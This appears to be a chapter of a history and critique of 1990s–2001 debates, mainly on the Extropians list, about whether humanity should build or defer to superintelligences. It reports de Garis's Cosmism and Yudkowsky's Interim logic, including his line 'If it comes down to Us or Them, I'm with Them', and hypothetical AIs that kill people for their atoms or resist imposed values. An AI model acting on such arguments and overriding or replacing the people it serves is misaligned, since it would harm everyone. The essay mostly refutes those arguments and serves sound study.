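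De Garis's audiences seemed just as torn. At the end of his talks, he asked them to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but about half did. Making the talks more frightening hardly changed the result. The vote is weak evidence of how many people would accept extinction, because the voters had chosen to attend a lecture on godlike machines and he didn't state the size of the risk. De Garis expected most people to side with the Terrans in the end.

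### The argument from greatness

De Garis never set out the central Cosmist argument in one place, but it is easy to piece together. The argument is that artilects would exceed humans as humans exceed insects, and that greater beings matter more than lesser ones, so creating artilects is worth the risk to humans, and perhaps worth more than that.

Comparisons of humans to insects come mostly from opponents of succession. De Garis pointed out that people swat mosquitoes even though a mosquito is a marvel of molecular engineering, and he offered this as a reason to fear artilects. The comparison is a forecast of how artilects might treat people, but a Cosmist also has to show that they would be right to treat people that way.

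De Garis used a story about bacteria to argue for building beings greater than humans. An alien visits the Earth three billion years ago and alters every bacterium to stop it evolving into anything larger, so there will never be plants, animals or Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis asked whether this would be a tragedy, even though the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic for the bacteria". Most people will probably feel that it would. But bacteria, as far as anyone knows, feel nothing and have no plans, so the story leaves out the harm that progress can do to beings with feelings and plans. Bacteria also survived the rise of larger creatures in enormous numbers, many of them inside us.

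"Greater" could mean that artilects can do more, that they can experience more, or that they count for more morally. The table of bits per second bears only on what they can do. If moral worth followed processing speed, switching off one of those supercomputers in 2008 would have been nearly as bad as killing a person, but nobody treated it that way. Hospitals don't allocate scarce beds by IQ either.

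The Cosmist has a better case if it rests on experience. If an artilect could really live 10^30 human lives in a second, and enjoy them, it would be hard to deny that its existence was an enormous good. De Garis had some reason to expect artilects to be conscious, because he thought engineers would begin by copying the brain. But he also expected artilects to redesign themselves beyond recognition, so they might not stay conscious. Even if they did, it would not follow that they would be entitled to kill us. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more happiness than people do from everything it consumes that maximising total happiness would require sacrificing everybody to it. He meant this as an objection to maximising. Someone who accepts the conclusion would still have to show that artilects would gain something by killing us, and de Garis's artilects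 could get their raw material from the asteroid belt. De Garis thought it plausible that they would ignore us and leave.

If an artilect counts for more than a human, that would matter in an emergency. Someone who can save either a child or a dog from a fire should save the child, but that doesn't give the child's family a right to kill the dog when there is no emergency. Cattle are a harder case, because people do kill them without an emergency. De Garis wrote that we have "no qualms" about it, though many people do. Those who don't often say that cattle lack something people have, such as the ability to plan a life. Humans would still have that ability even if an artilect had much more of it.

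A Cosmist could reply that artilects might have some further quality that makes the ability to plan a life insignificant, and that we can't perceive it any more than a cow can perceive our qualities. De Garis came close to this when he wrote that we are too dumb to know what the artilects' equivalent of Beethoven's Ninth would be. He may be right, but if so, nobody can yet say that it would be worth dying for.

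De Garis wrote that, for Cosmists, one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion human beings. The only basis he gave for this number was that a hand-held artilect would process roughly that many times more bits per second than a brain. The number would justify killing all of the roughly six billion people alive in 2001 for a one-in-a-hundred-trillion chance of producing a single artilect. De Garis recoiled from much better odds, which suggests that he did not really believe the number.

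De Garis's talk of a "cosmic tragedy" has a similar problem. He thought it almost certain that countless other civilisations had already built artilects. If so, the universe would lose little if humans built none. And if humans are insignificant because they are small on the scale of a galaxy, an asteroid-sized artilect is insignificant too.

### A glitch on the curve

Jim Fehlinger brought up de Garis's scenario on the Extropians list on 16 January 2001, in the same discussion as the argument about Moravec's Exes. The previous summer he had heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil give a talk with graphs showing that progress is exponential. The Great Depression was a visible dip on the graph of economic growth, but it was soon made up. It had occurred to Fehlinger that if machines exterminated humanity, a later graph of the same kind might show it as a "barely-visible glitch". To the minds filling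 the solar system a few years later, the loss of several billion human brains might matter no more than a year's road deaths do to us, or the loss of a few cells to one person.

He wrote that de Garis's war, like the Depression, would be a time of terrible suffering for the people in it, and that many people would think anyone who could contemplate it with detachment "must be a bit of a monster". He named Yudkowsky as an example of such detachment, and Yudkowsky answered the charge. If anything, the comparison with the Depression understates the harm, because most people who lived through the 1930s, or at least their children, shared in the recovery, whereas nobody killed by the machines would be alive for the rest of the graph's curve.

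The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross replied later that day that new technologies rarely destroy old ones and usually just push them into a niche. Cinema shrank the theatre without killing it, and television did the same to cinema. But theatres survive because people still buy tickets, and it isn't clear who would support humans in a similar way. De Garis had instead cited the extinction of more than 99 per cent of all species.

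Stross's other objection, which does not depend on the history, was to any position that required humans to get out of the way in the name of progress, as opposed to one that offered to coexist without coercion. He said he would be "somewhat surprised and offended" by such a position. A Cosmist could answer that Cosmism only risks people's deaths and does not require them, but the Terrans would also have to run that risk, which they would have refused. In 1990 de Garis had considered sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their artilects and take the consequences themselves, but he saw that this might not work because the artilects could come back. Even Cosmists who promised to leave everyone else alone could not promise that the artilects would do the same.

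## Leaving the question to a superintelligence

De Garis wanted people to decide whether to build their successors, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Fehlinger had picked out for his detachment, thought people were unable to judge. In messages to the Extropians list from December 1996, when he was 17, to early 1999, he argued that nobody yet knew what was worth doing but that a superintelligence could find out. He concluded that people should build one and accept its verdict, even if the verdict was that humanity should die. His argument requires only that machines be better judges than we are, not that they be our children or lead better lives.

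### "The Powers will be ethical"

On 3 December 1996, Yudkowsky replied to another subscriber who had accused him of worshipping the Singularity. He said his confidence in the Powers came from thinking about how minds handle goals. Most goals serve other goals. A man crosses the room to get a tissue, and he wants the tissue to stop his nose itching. It helps him to question the goal of crossing the room, because there may be a tissue within reach. If he keeps asking what each goal is for, he usually ends up at one that evolution or his upbringing put there, which Yudkowsky did not count as a justification. A mind that questioned everything would go on to look for a goal that justified itself. Yudkowsky called this goal the Meaning of Life and compared it to the First Cause, the uncaused cause that some philosophers put at the start of all the others.

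The other subscriber had asked Yudkowsky whose life he meant, since to him the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him. Yudkowsky answered that a self-justifying goal would not depend on who was looking at it, any more than a First Cause would. But even if every chain of reasons ends somewhere, the chains need not all end in the same place. One person's may end with her children and another's with music.

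Yudkowsky had not found the Meaning himself, so he adopted an "Interim Meaning" of finding it through the Singularity. He expected the Powers to reason the same way. If human lives have objective meaning, he wrote, the Powers will know it. If they don't, he did not care, ethically speaking, "if we get ground up for spare atoms". He believed that human lives do have objective meaning, and concluded that the Powers would not kill us. Later that month a subscriber called Hara Ra remarked that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned the thread into theology.

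In September 1998, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) was still sure that the Powers would be ethical but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart, since simple efficiency might require it. He had once assumed that he would survive and become a Power, but he had grown suspicious of how often his philosophy matched his wishes. He now asked whether it was so horrible "if humanity dies giving birth to something greater", and said that his dedication to the Singularity would hardly change if the probabilities of the various outcomes moved anywhere between 0 and 90 per cent. He was right to distrust convenient conclusions, but being inconvenient doesn't make a conclusion more likely to be true.

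Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, reduced humanity's prospects to whether superintelligences need our atoms, whether they value humans, and, if they do, whether they would upgrade us by force. In his analysis, if they need the atoms and don't value us, "we're dead". If they value us and are willing to use force, we become superintelligences too. If they value us but leave the choice to us, we live in a simulated world until we grow up. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and the arguments changed from month to month. He concluded that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers and didn't need one.

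### The Interim logic

Yudkowsky thought he didn't need one because he had an argument for the Singularity that did not depend on the answers. On 2 December 1998 he told the list that the argument was "a tight logic chain of minimal length", and he challenged anyone to produce a shorter one. He wanted pure logic because he distrusted the goals that people are born with. He thought they were left over from hunter-gatherer tribes and served evolution's purposes instead of ours. In his view, someone who puts survival first is only embracing "a set of genetic puppet strings".

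A subscriber asked to see the chain, and the next day Yudkowsky posted what he called the Interim logic. In outline it runs:

1. Start with no goals and no initial values.
2. Either at least one goal has nonzero value or all goals have zero value. Nobody knows how likely each possibility is. But if all goals have zero value, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility cancels out of every choice. One can therefore act as if some goal has value, without knowing which.
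3. Superintelligence is the best way to find out what has value, and a superintelligence would try to assign the correct values and choose by them. Creating a superintelligence therefore has positive value, as a means to the unknown goal.

He added that step 2 only permits people to act as if something has value, and does not prove that anything does. He described both claims about superintelligence in step 3 as very probable but too complex to justify in the message.

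Alongside the logic, Yudkowsky listed two assumptions. LA1, a "logical assumption", was that moral questions have real answers that are unique, the same for every observer and independent of anyone's opinion. RA1, a "rational assumption", was "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you." He called the pair Externalism. When he restated it in January 1999, he added that objective morality is probably as strange and unintuitive as quantum physics, since human instincts have no influence on it.

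Yudkowsky said that the Singularity logic did not rely on LA1, and he did not claim that LA1 was true. "I don't necessarily _believe_ in objective morality," he wrote on 12 January 1999, but he thought his best course was to act as if he did. He argued that if LA1 is false, he can do whatever he wants and there is no true reason why he is wrong, and what he wants is to behave as if LA1 is true. But by the same reasoning, if there is no objective morality, other people can also do whatever they want. Most people want to live, so they would have as good a reason to stop him as he has to go ahead.

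Step 3 is attractive because finding out what matters seems useful whatever the answer turns out to be, but there are exceptions. Suppose that what matters is that nobody should die against their will, and that the superintelligence needs everybody's atoms to build a computer large enough to work this out. It would then find the right answer only after killing everyone.

Yudkowsky also needed the superintelligence to act on whatever it discovered, and he sometimes made this true by definition. When someone complained that they had never seen a non-circular definition of "objective morality", he proposed "the set of choices made by an SI". He hoped that all superintelligences would make the same choices, or at least that some choices would be ruled out for all of them. But if "right" means whatever a superintelligence chooses, then one that boils people alive is acting rightly, and people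 who are told it will be ethical learn nothing about what it will do to them.

The Interim logic was both a reason to build an AI and a design for one. A programmer who wanted a utilitarian AI would have to give it an unjustified goal labelled "happiness", whereas an Externalist AI could begin with every goal at zero. In February 1999 Yudkowsky told Bostrom that he could write an AI that ran without initial goals, even if morality was subjective. Perhaps he could have, but that has no bearing on whether people should set aside the goals they already have.

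### Where the zero comes from

Step 2 is a comparison of expected values. To find the expected value of an action, you multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. Let p be the probability that something has objective value, and let V(A) be how good action A would be in that case. Then

EV(A) = p × V(A) + (1 − p) × 0

The essayist Brian Tomasik, in *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, writes the argument in nearly this form and notes that Yudkowsky held a version of it in 1997. To choose between launching a superintelligence and waiting, subtract one expected value from the other:

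EV(launch) − EV(wait) = p × [V(launch) − V(wait)]

The algebra correctly shows that the size of p doesn't affect which option wins, as long as p is more than zero. Someone who sees one chance in a million that anything has objective value should therefore choose exactly as if they were certain that something does.

Years later, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky pointed out that the argument works just as well if every outcome has a utility of 100 instead of zero, because the hundreds cancel too. His former self, whom he calls "Eliezer1997", had thought of utility as "a sort of stuff" that outcomes contain, when it is really a way of representing preferences between outcomes.

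Step 2 requires that all outcomes are equally good if nothing has objective value. People would disagree, because they would still prefer some outcomes to others. Most, for example, would strongly object to being killed for their atoms.

Dan Fabulich, writing from Yale, posted *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* to the list on 24 March (Fabulich, 1999). He denied that "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value" were the only possibilities, because a goal might have value to one person and to nobody else. If an AI broke him down for spare parts, he argued, it might value the result positively while he valued it negatively. If value is subjective, both would be correct, and he should not support building the AI.

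Fabulich's objection changes the formula. Let W(A) be how much people want what A would bring about, and put it where the zero was:

EV(launch) − EV(wait) = p × [V(launch) − V(wait)] + (1 − p) × [W(launch) − W(wait)]

Suppose launching is 10 units better than waiting if objective value exists. If it doesn't, launching kills everyone, and people prefer waiting by 1,000 units. Launching is then better only if p, the probability that objective value exists, is greater than 1,000/1,010, or about 99 per cent. When the case without objective value counted as zero, launching was better even if p was one in a million.

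Made-up units are weak evidence about the real choice, and Tomasik concedes that the values of different moral theories have no definite exchange rate.

Someone who believes in objective value could insist that even the smallest amount of it outweighs any amount of desire, but nothing in the Interim logic supports that additional claim.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tests this kind of reasoning with a story about an angel called Martha, who knows whether there are moral facts beyond the natural world. She will give you a hundred dollars if there are, and burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive if there aren't. Someone who puts the chance of such facts at 1 per cent, and thinks that nothing matters without them, should value the deal at one dollar and accept. Carlsmith's answer is "hell no". He points out that without facts about what anyone should do, it isn't a fact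 that anyone should be indifferent to the burning, so people remain free to care, and most would.

Yudkowsky's partial answer was that wants don't deserve a place in the formula. In January 1999 he wrote that "subjective" means "evolution is pulling my strings". But if nothing has objective value, there is nothing objectively wrong with having one's strings pulled. Tomasik adds that caring only about moral truth is itself a subjective choice, and he asks people who make it whether they would eat live babies if moral truth required it.

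Yudkowsky replied to Fabulich the same day that he had separated the Interim system from objective morality. The AI would assume that one option was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he liked. This assumption may let an AI start acting, but Yudkowsky concedes the objection by making it, since the option that is most correct to the AI may be to use Fabulich as raw material. By September 2000 Yudkowsky had changed his mind and wanted to give an AI default goals in case there was no "meaning of life".

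### "I'm with Them"

In December 1998, though, Yudkowsky was still willing to accept whatever the argument implied. Paul Hughes, another subscriber, had said that he would not give up his life for a higher intelligence. On 4 December Yudkowsky answered with a hypothetical in which someone falls back in time and can either cause or prevent the extermination of the Neanderthals by the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. He said he knew of no more morally ambiguous question. "I can't decide," he wrote. "I won't decide unless I have to."

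The Neanderthal case is hard for us partly because we are on the winning side; a Neanderthal would not have found it ambiguous. Preventing the extermination might have meant that nobody now alive was ever born, and people are understandably reluctant to wish they had never existed. But that reluctance is a preference for the people who actually exist, and in the case of superintelligence the same preference favours humanity.

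In discussing the case, Yudkowsky said that he had "never proposed to personally exterminate humanity". He was willing to accept that extermination might be right, and he would leave that decision to a superintelligence even if he knew that everyone would die as a result. He added that he would hardly be disappointed if people could grow slowly into Powers instead.

Hughes had argued that he should put his own awareness first because he was more certain of it than of anything else. In the same message, Yudkowsky replied that this confused certainty with desire. He was more certain that the Second World War had happened than that superintelligence was possible, but he preferred superintelligence. He then gave his best-known estimates, a 98 per cent probability that the Singularity was a good thing and only 40 per cent that human awareness was.

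Both figures assume that meaning exists, so they don't measure how likely it is that anything matters. Yudkowsky could claim to have no idea what was good and still be 98 per cent sure that the Singularity was, because in the Interim logic the Singularity is a means, and he thought it would serve almost any end. Human awareness might be an end in itself, and he could only guess about ends. The 98 per cent figure depends on step 3, and it should be much lower if a superintelligence might not look for the good or might not act on it.

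Yudkowsky's most quoted line, "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them", comes from a message of 11 January 1999 about a puzzle he was discussing with a subscriber named Keith Elis. If the logical thing for superintelligences to do is to wipe out the mortals who created them, and the mortals can see this, then the mortals won't create them. A superintelligence would therefore benefit from looking illogical, but the mortals would know that too. Elis had called the potential victims "gaussians". Yudkowsky preferred "mortals", because he considered himself slightly unusual for a human but still "well within the mortal side". He ended the sentence about siding with "Them" by saying that it would be megalomaniac to expect any special treatment in return.

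So he was siding with the Powers while counting himself among the people they might kill. His position was not selfish, and nothing in the message suggests that he wanted a conflict or meant to start one. But he was still saying which side he would take if one happened. Yudkowsky is also a counterexample to the puzzle's assumption that mortals who foresee their own extermination will refuse to build the machine, since he had foreseen the possibility and still wanted to build it.

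Yudkowsky did accept limits on how to reach the Singularity. In his reply to Bostrom on 4 December, he wrote that for him "the ends cannot justify the means". He thought any being short of superintelligence was still bound by game theory, by which he meant the rules that allow people to cooperate. He would not grossly violate those rules. This rules out murdering opponents or starting de Garis's war.

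Yudkowsky's rule restrained him from nearly every other crime, but it did not rule out launching a superintelligence that could kill everybody. In the same paragraph, he denied that he would be responsible for the actions of an ethical superintelligence, even if he had created it and correctly predicted what it would do. Normally, someone who releases something he knows will kill his neighbours is responsible for killing them. Yudkowsky could reply that an ethical superintelligence would kill only if killing was right, so he would not be to blame. But he would have to release it before he knew whether it was ethical.

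### A year's delay

Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, thought the Interim logic was interesting but unsound. In a message of 4 December 1998, he challenged RA1. He granted that people may not know the whole moral truth for certain, but argued that probably everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that they could easily list many other things they knew. He asked whether all of it was supposed to be a huge illusion.

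If people do know some moral truths, they have something to weigh against the Singularity. Bostrom imagined a case in which postponing it by one year would dramatically increase the chances that everyone alive would survive it. He felt "pretty sure" that waiting would be right. He wanted superintelligence too, eventually, but he thought that people should first work out what could go wrong, so that they could survive and upload. He thought it would be good for posthumans to exist, and also good for us to become them.

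Yudkowsky replied about three hours later. He would not say that he knew torture for fun was wrong, only that it was "with at least 90% probability, not right", though he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. Two days later he concluded that they were "basically in agreement", since Bostrom was happy to speak of probabilities instead of certainties. They still disagreed, because Bostrom's point was that probable moral knowledge is enough to act on. Yudkowsky could hardly deny this if he would shoot someone on 90 per cent confidence. He was less confident about the value of human awareness, but even 40 per cent confidence that it was valuable would justify waiting a year to save everyone, unless he thought it was likely to be positively bad.

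His main reply was that people could leave the matter to the superintelligences. If it is morally important that people now alive survive, he argued, the superintelligences will see this and be bound by it. If it isn't, they won't be, and the delay would have been based on a mistake. He asked why people should impose their "moral guesses" on beings who would know better.

This deals with only one danger, that a wise and moral superintelligence might wrongly choose to kill people. People could also die because the builders made a mistake, because governments fought over the machine, or because an early version did terrible damage before it became wise. Bostrom's year might prevent any of these. The duty he described falls on the people deciding when to launch, so they can't leave it to a being that will exist only after they have decided. Similarly, parents hiring a nanny shouldn't skip checking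 her references just because a good nanny would treat the children well.

Yudkowsky acknowledged the gap, writing that if the superintelligences were not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it". Trying it would be reasonable if people could try again after a failure. But this experiment may kill everyone, so not knowing how to check in advance is a reason to spend the year looking for a way.

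He also thought delay was dangerous. He had told Hughes two days earlier that as technology advances, it takes fewer resources to destroy the world, until a single person with nanotechnology could do it. He thought no group could hold the technology back for long, because any group large enough to develop the necessary tools would include someone who cheated. Humanity might wipe itself out in any year without a superintelligence, and people would keep dying in the meantime.

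These are good reasons for haste, and they can be weighed against Bostrom's reasons for delay. At Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die each year, a little under 1 per cent of the six billion alive at the time. Counting only those six billion, a year's delay is worth it if it improves everyone's chance of surviving the Singularity by more than about one percentage point. If there is also, say, a 1 per cent chance each year that humanity destroys itself, the improvement has to be more than about two points. Bostrom had stipulated a dramatic increase, so in his example waiting is clearly better. Yudkowsky doubted that delay would bring such an increase in the real world.

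That part of the quarrel was about facts, and Yudkowsky was less attached to speed than he sounded. He didn't morally care when the Singularity happened "as long as it's in the next thousand years or so", and he thought that any tradeoff between its timing and its probability should favour probability. When asked about a one-year delay that would save everyone, he said his answer would depend on how the delay affected the probability of a Singularity, whereas Bostrom's would have depended on how many people lived.

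Bostrom had expected Yudkowsky to dismiss the wish to survive as an accident of evolution, and didn't see why that mattered. The laws of physics may be arbitrary too, he argued, and are no less real. "Good" is also a word in a human language, so it isn't surprising if its meaning has something to do with human concerns. Yudkowsky answered with a parody in which someone five hundred years ago defends a flat Earth on the ground that "real" and "true" are also human words. The parody works only if goodness, like the shape of the Earth, doesn't depend on what people care about. This is again LA1, which Yudkowsky had said he didn't necessarily believe.

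## Whether greater intelligence brings better motives

Even if LA1 is true, and goodness depends on human concerns no more than the shape of the Earth does, it might not be safe to leave humanity's fate to a superintelligence. Anyone who defers to a wiser mind relies on three separate claims: truth (there is an objective answer about what is good), knowledge (a superintelligence would find it) and motivation (finding it would lead the superintelligence to act on it).

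If truth fails, the machine has nothing to discover, and people who obey it are only obeying its tastes. If knowledge fails, it acts on a mistake. If motivation fails, it understands perfectly well that killing everyone is wrong and does it anyway. So

P(deference works) = P(truth) × P(knowledge, given truth) × P(motivation, given both)

Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each claim should be only about 73 per cent sure that the machine will do the right thing.

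Yudkowsky's Interim logic set aside only the case in which there is no moral truth, on the ground that nothing is then at stake. He could not use the same argument to dismiss the case in which there is a moral truth but the machine is not motivated to follow it, because something of value may then be lost even by his own standards.

### Goals as a kind of opinion

*Ethics and Morality* (Yudkowsky 1997) helps to explain why Yudkowsky did not treat motivation as a separate claim in 1998. It compared right and wrong to complex numbers, which involve the square root of minus one. Nobody can picture 2 + 3i cows, but quantum physics depends on such numbers. Yudkowsky suggested asking a religious friend whether God could make the Holocaust good by declaring it so. Anyone who says no, he argued, has admitted that right and wrong are independent of both God and humanity, and has lost any guarantee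 that human ideas about them are correct.

He went further and said that goals, like opinions, "have objective truth values". He thought that a person who gives up a false goal has not surrendered to anybody, just as a scientist who gives up a false theory has not. On this view, a better thinker gets better goals in the same way as it gets better physics.

Finney (1998), in a message of 4 December, could not see what would make one set of goals the true one. He defined a moral system as a way of ranking the available actions, in every situation, from best to worst. Since a computer program can produce such a ranking, and there are infinitely many programs, he asked what singles out the one that represents "absolute morality". Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know whether there was such a thing, but that there are also endless possible descriptions of the world, and people still believe that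 one of them is true. He hoped that something picked out the correct morality too, on a level from which he and Finney would "look like goldfish".

The comparison is weakest for motives. If a machine's theory of gravity is false, its rockets will crash, and a competent machine will notice. But a machine with a false ranking of actions will still succeed in carrying out the one it ranks highest, so nothing will seem to have gone wrong.

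### The exchange of 6 and 7 December

In his next message to Yudkowsky, Bostrom distinguished knowing what is good from being motivated to do it. He agreed that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise good and bad. But some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness would become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He wanted the builders to give a superintelligence strong moral drives and link them to a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

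Yudkowsky replied on 6 December that this was "exactly the wrong answer". In September he had defended his "Prime Directive of AI" on the list: "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." A goal passed his test if the AI could have thought of it on its own by pure logic. He called any other goal a "coercion", and he expected coercions to make an AI irrational in ways its builders would not foresee. The writer Damien Broderick had asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. The test is also so strict that "don't kill people" fails it, because nobody has derived a reason to spare human beings by pure logic.

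Yudkowsky made a better objection in his December message, one that doesn't depend on the Prime Directive. He asked Bostrom to define "human" and warned that if the definition was a little too rigid, the machine might keep people alive for "googolplexes of years", long after they had lost their minds, while forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He would have preferred a quick death to that. He also thought that errors in the AI's initial values would either cancel out or grow as it became more intelligent, and he worried that if they grew, nobody could predict where it would end up.

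He put the chance that coercions would lead to "paradise" rather than extermination at 1 per cent. Even then, the builders would have to stop people from enhancing their own intelligence or impose the same coercions on them. The need to constrain people permanently lowered his estimate by another factor of 100, to one in 10,000.

Yudkowsky did not derive either figure, and 1 per cent is not obviously a reason to give up. If everyone would otherwise die, a 1 per cent chance of saving six billion people is worth 60 million lives on average. What could make the attempt a bad idea is the risk of hell. Count extermination as 0, paradise as 1 and hell as −k, and let h be the probability of hell. Building in the values is then worthwhile if

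0.01 > h × k

Yudkowsky thought that people would "inevitably" create hells, so for him the attempt failed this test. Bostrom (1998), replying the next evening, thought the risk was "pretty slim" and that smart safeguards could reduce it. Much of their disagreement is therefore about h, which neither could measure.

Under Bostrom's plan, the builders would define a moral system that valued people's survival and their gradual growth into posthumans, and give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He said they would not need to foresee every case, because the superintelligence could work out how they had meant the system to apply. They could let humans or their descendants overrule the other rules by democratic decision, instead of prescribing a fixed treatment for humans. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the builders got it wrong, Bostrom answered, "Then possibly we're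 fucked."

The democratic clause would let the bored immortals vote to change the rules. But someone would still have to decide who counts as a human descendant, and whether an upload who makes ten thousand copies of herself gets ten thousand votes. A superintelligence that preferred a particular result might also be very good at persuading the voters.

Yudkowsky compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that people could not stop, and said they might be run over trying to slow it down. Bostrom proposed climbing aboard before it picked up speed and getting into the driver's seat.

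Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagreed most over whether to try to make the machines kind to humans at all. Yudkowsky wrote that ensuring this kindness would be no better than torturing children to death, and that he was much surer it was evil. Yet two days earlier he would not say he knew that torture for fun was wrong. That caution should also have kept him from being so certain that ensuring kindness was wrong. Bostrom was prepared to insist on human survival even if that was slightly immoral.

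On 8 December another subscriber, John Clark, objected that nobody can outsmart a vastly more intelligent being by hardwiring its actions. Bostrom agreed that coercion was the wrong approach and said the trick was to choose values that would leave superintelligences not wanting to hurt anyone: "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police." This part of his position has lasted best. A machine that wants to help people has no reason to look for a way around its restraints, as one that wants to harm them would.

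Yudkowsky's worry about definitions has lasted too, and Bostrom came to share much of it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) described a well-meaning team that mistakenly creates a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He also warned of a "false utopia" that people would welcome at first, although it had irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. His 1998 remark that Yudkowsky could surely think of good safety measures if he put his mind to it seems too optimistic by comparison.

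The 2003 paper also defends a limited form of deferring to a wiser mind. People who are unsure how to judge an outcome could ask a superintelligence to estimate how they would judge it after thinking carefully for a very long time. They would rely on its knowledge, but they would first have to give it the motive to answer honestly and act on the answer. This would not require morality to be objective, since the question is what they themselves would conclude.

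### RatioBot

The argument resumed in February 1999, in a thread about what an FAQ should say on "posthuman mind control". Bostrom wrote, "Understanding is not enough; the will must also be there." Billy Brown, another subscriber, called Bostrom's proposal a mind control system. Bostrom preferred "motivation system" and said every agent needs one. Evolution gave humans theirs, he argued, and nobody thinks a mother's love for her children is an alien force controlling her. He saw no reason to think differently of an AI whose designers had made it love people.

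Earlier in the thread, Bostrom had argued that a being never wants to change its fundamental values, just as people don't try to abolish their survival instinct. Yudkowsky had replied on 23 February that he was trying to abolish his, since a product of evolution was unlikely to match the right thing to do. He said he had a formal result showing that a system reasoning with probabilities would generate goals "totally independent of what goals they start with". For example, joy is more likely to be good than pain. A machine that isn't certain all goals are equal can use such differences to choose its goals, but only if it already cares about what is probably good.

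To explain what he meant by a fundamental value, Bostrom imagined a robot called RatioBot, which exists on a computer screen. One part of it is a long list of possible states of its world, each with a number for its value. The other part simulates every sequence of actions the robot could take over the next ten moves, looks up the resulting states on the list, and picks the sequence that leads to the highest number. RatioBotII is smarter because it has a third part that looks further ahead and sets subgoals. Its subgoals change as it learns, but the list stays the same.

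Yudkowsky objected that human minds don't work that way. He thought people's purposes were propositions like any other, and that people drop a purpose when its justification fails. He was right about many purposes. A doctor who learns that a drug doesn't work will stop prescribing it, but she does so because she has a deeper goal, which is to cure her patients. RatioBot has no goal deeper than its list, so nothing it discovers about the world can count against the list. Bostrom readily agreed that humans are not like RatioBot, but his argument required only that somebody could build a machine that was.

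Yudkowsky also asked whether Bostrom would change his goals or refuse to listen if a Power told him that all Powers shared his values except bliss. Bostrom said he might conclude that he had misdescribed what he wanted. His own wishes were not entirely clear to him, he said, and he would be treating the Power as an expert on those wishes rather than as an authority on what he ought to want. When Yudkowsky asked whether Bostrom's fundamental values were true, Bostrom answered that he didn't understand the question.

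### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

By September 2000 Yudkowsky was taking the danger more seriously. When a subscriber, Jon Reeves, asked why an AI would bother to exterminate several billion people, Yudkowsky answered that it might see no particular difference between humans and other matter and use them for spare parts, without having any motive to exterminate them as such. Two days earlier, another subscriber had imagined an AI resenting demands from lesser minds, and Yudkowsky had replied that such feelings came from human evolution. Human kindness also came from evolution, so by the same reasoning nobody should assume an AI would have it.

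In a series of autobiographical posts, Yudkowsky described what had changed his mind. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled thinking in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. His old theory gave no reason to respect that preference, because if nothing is right, respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But these people would have a motive to oppose his project and support a different one, and Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, would probably be among them. Yudkowsky began to work out a fallback morality for the AI, in case superintelligences did not get their motives from pure logic. To do this, he had to think in detail for the first time about how to put a morality into a machine.

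In the post, Yudkowsky presents this as his own thought, although Dan Fabulich had made nearly the same objection to him in March 1999. Yudkowsky admitted that he wasn't sure of the order of events in those years and could hardly bear to read his old writing. The archive is therefore better evidence than the post of what he believed at the time.

On 16 January 2001, after Fehlinger complained that Yudkowsky was indifferent to humanity's fate, Dale Johnstone suggested that by "humanity" he must have meant human-ness, not the people now living. Yudkowsky thanked Johnstone for putting it perfectly. He said he had moved his "default assumption" from objective morality to Friendly AI, his term for AI deliberately designed to be benevolent. He now thought that individuals could opt out of the Singularity, that a friendly superintelligence might take additional effort, and that the Singularity would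 come in 2008 instead of 2025. But he said some views had not changed since the day he first heard the word "Singularity". He had always wanted to stop the 150,000 deaths a day, and he still believed there had never been any "conflict of interest between humanity and the Singularity".

The claim that there was no conflict fits Yudkowsky's earliest beliefs fairly well, but not what he wrote in 1998. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he described finding the word "Singularity" in a book of Vinge's and thinking that Vinge was right, and that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. He was sure then that the Powers would be ethical and would upgrade him. But by the time he wrote the message, he was willing to accept that his only reward would be "a painful death" for himself, the people he loved and the whole human race. That December he would not go so far as to say that he was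 in a hurry for people's sake instead of the Singularity's, and a month later he sided with "Them" against "Us". Johnstone's interpretation doesn't reconcile the claim with these messages, because they are about people dying.

The claim can be read more charitably. Yudkowsky had believed that if anything was right, building a superintelligence was, and it followed that nobody could have a *justifiable* interest in opposing it. In that sense, even a man whom an ethical Power takes apart for his atoms has no conflict with the Power, although he would surely disagree. Few readers in 2001 would have understood the claim that way.

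Yudkowsky was not eager for anyone to die. In March 1999, he said that he would not let badly programmed AIs of less than human intelligence wipe out humanity. Bostrom remarked that he didn't want superhuman AIs to wipe him out either. Yudkowsky was content to let transhumans judge for themselves, but added that he would "actively oppose ANY attempt to wipe out humanity", because an entity intelligent enough to do it without risk of a horrible mistake should be able to succeed despite him. His opposition would in effect test the entity's power rather than its motives, so a superintelligent paperclip maker would pass.

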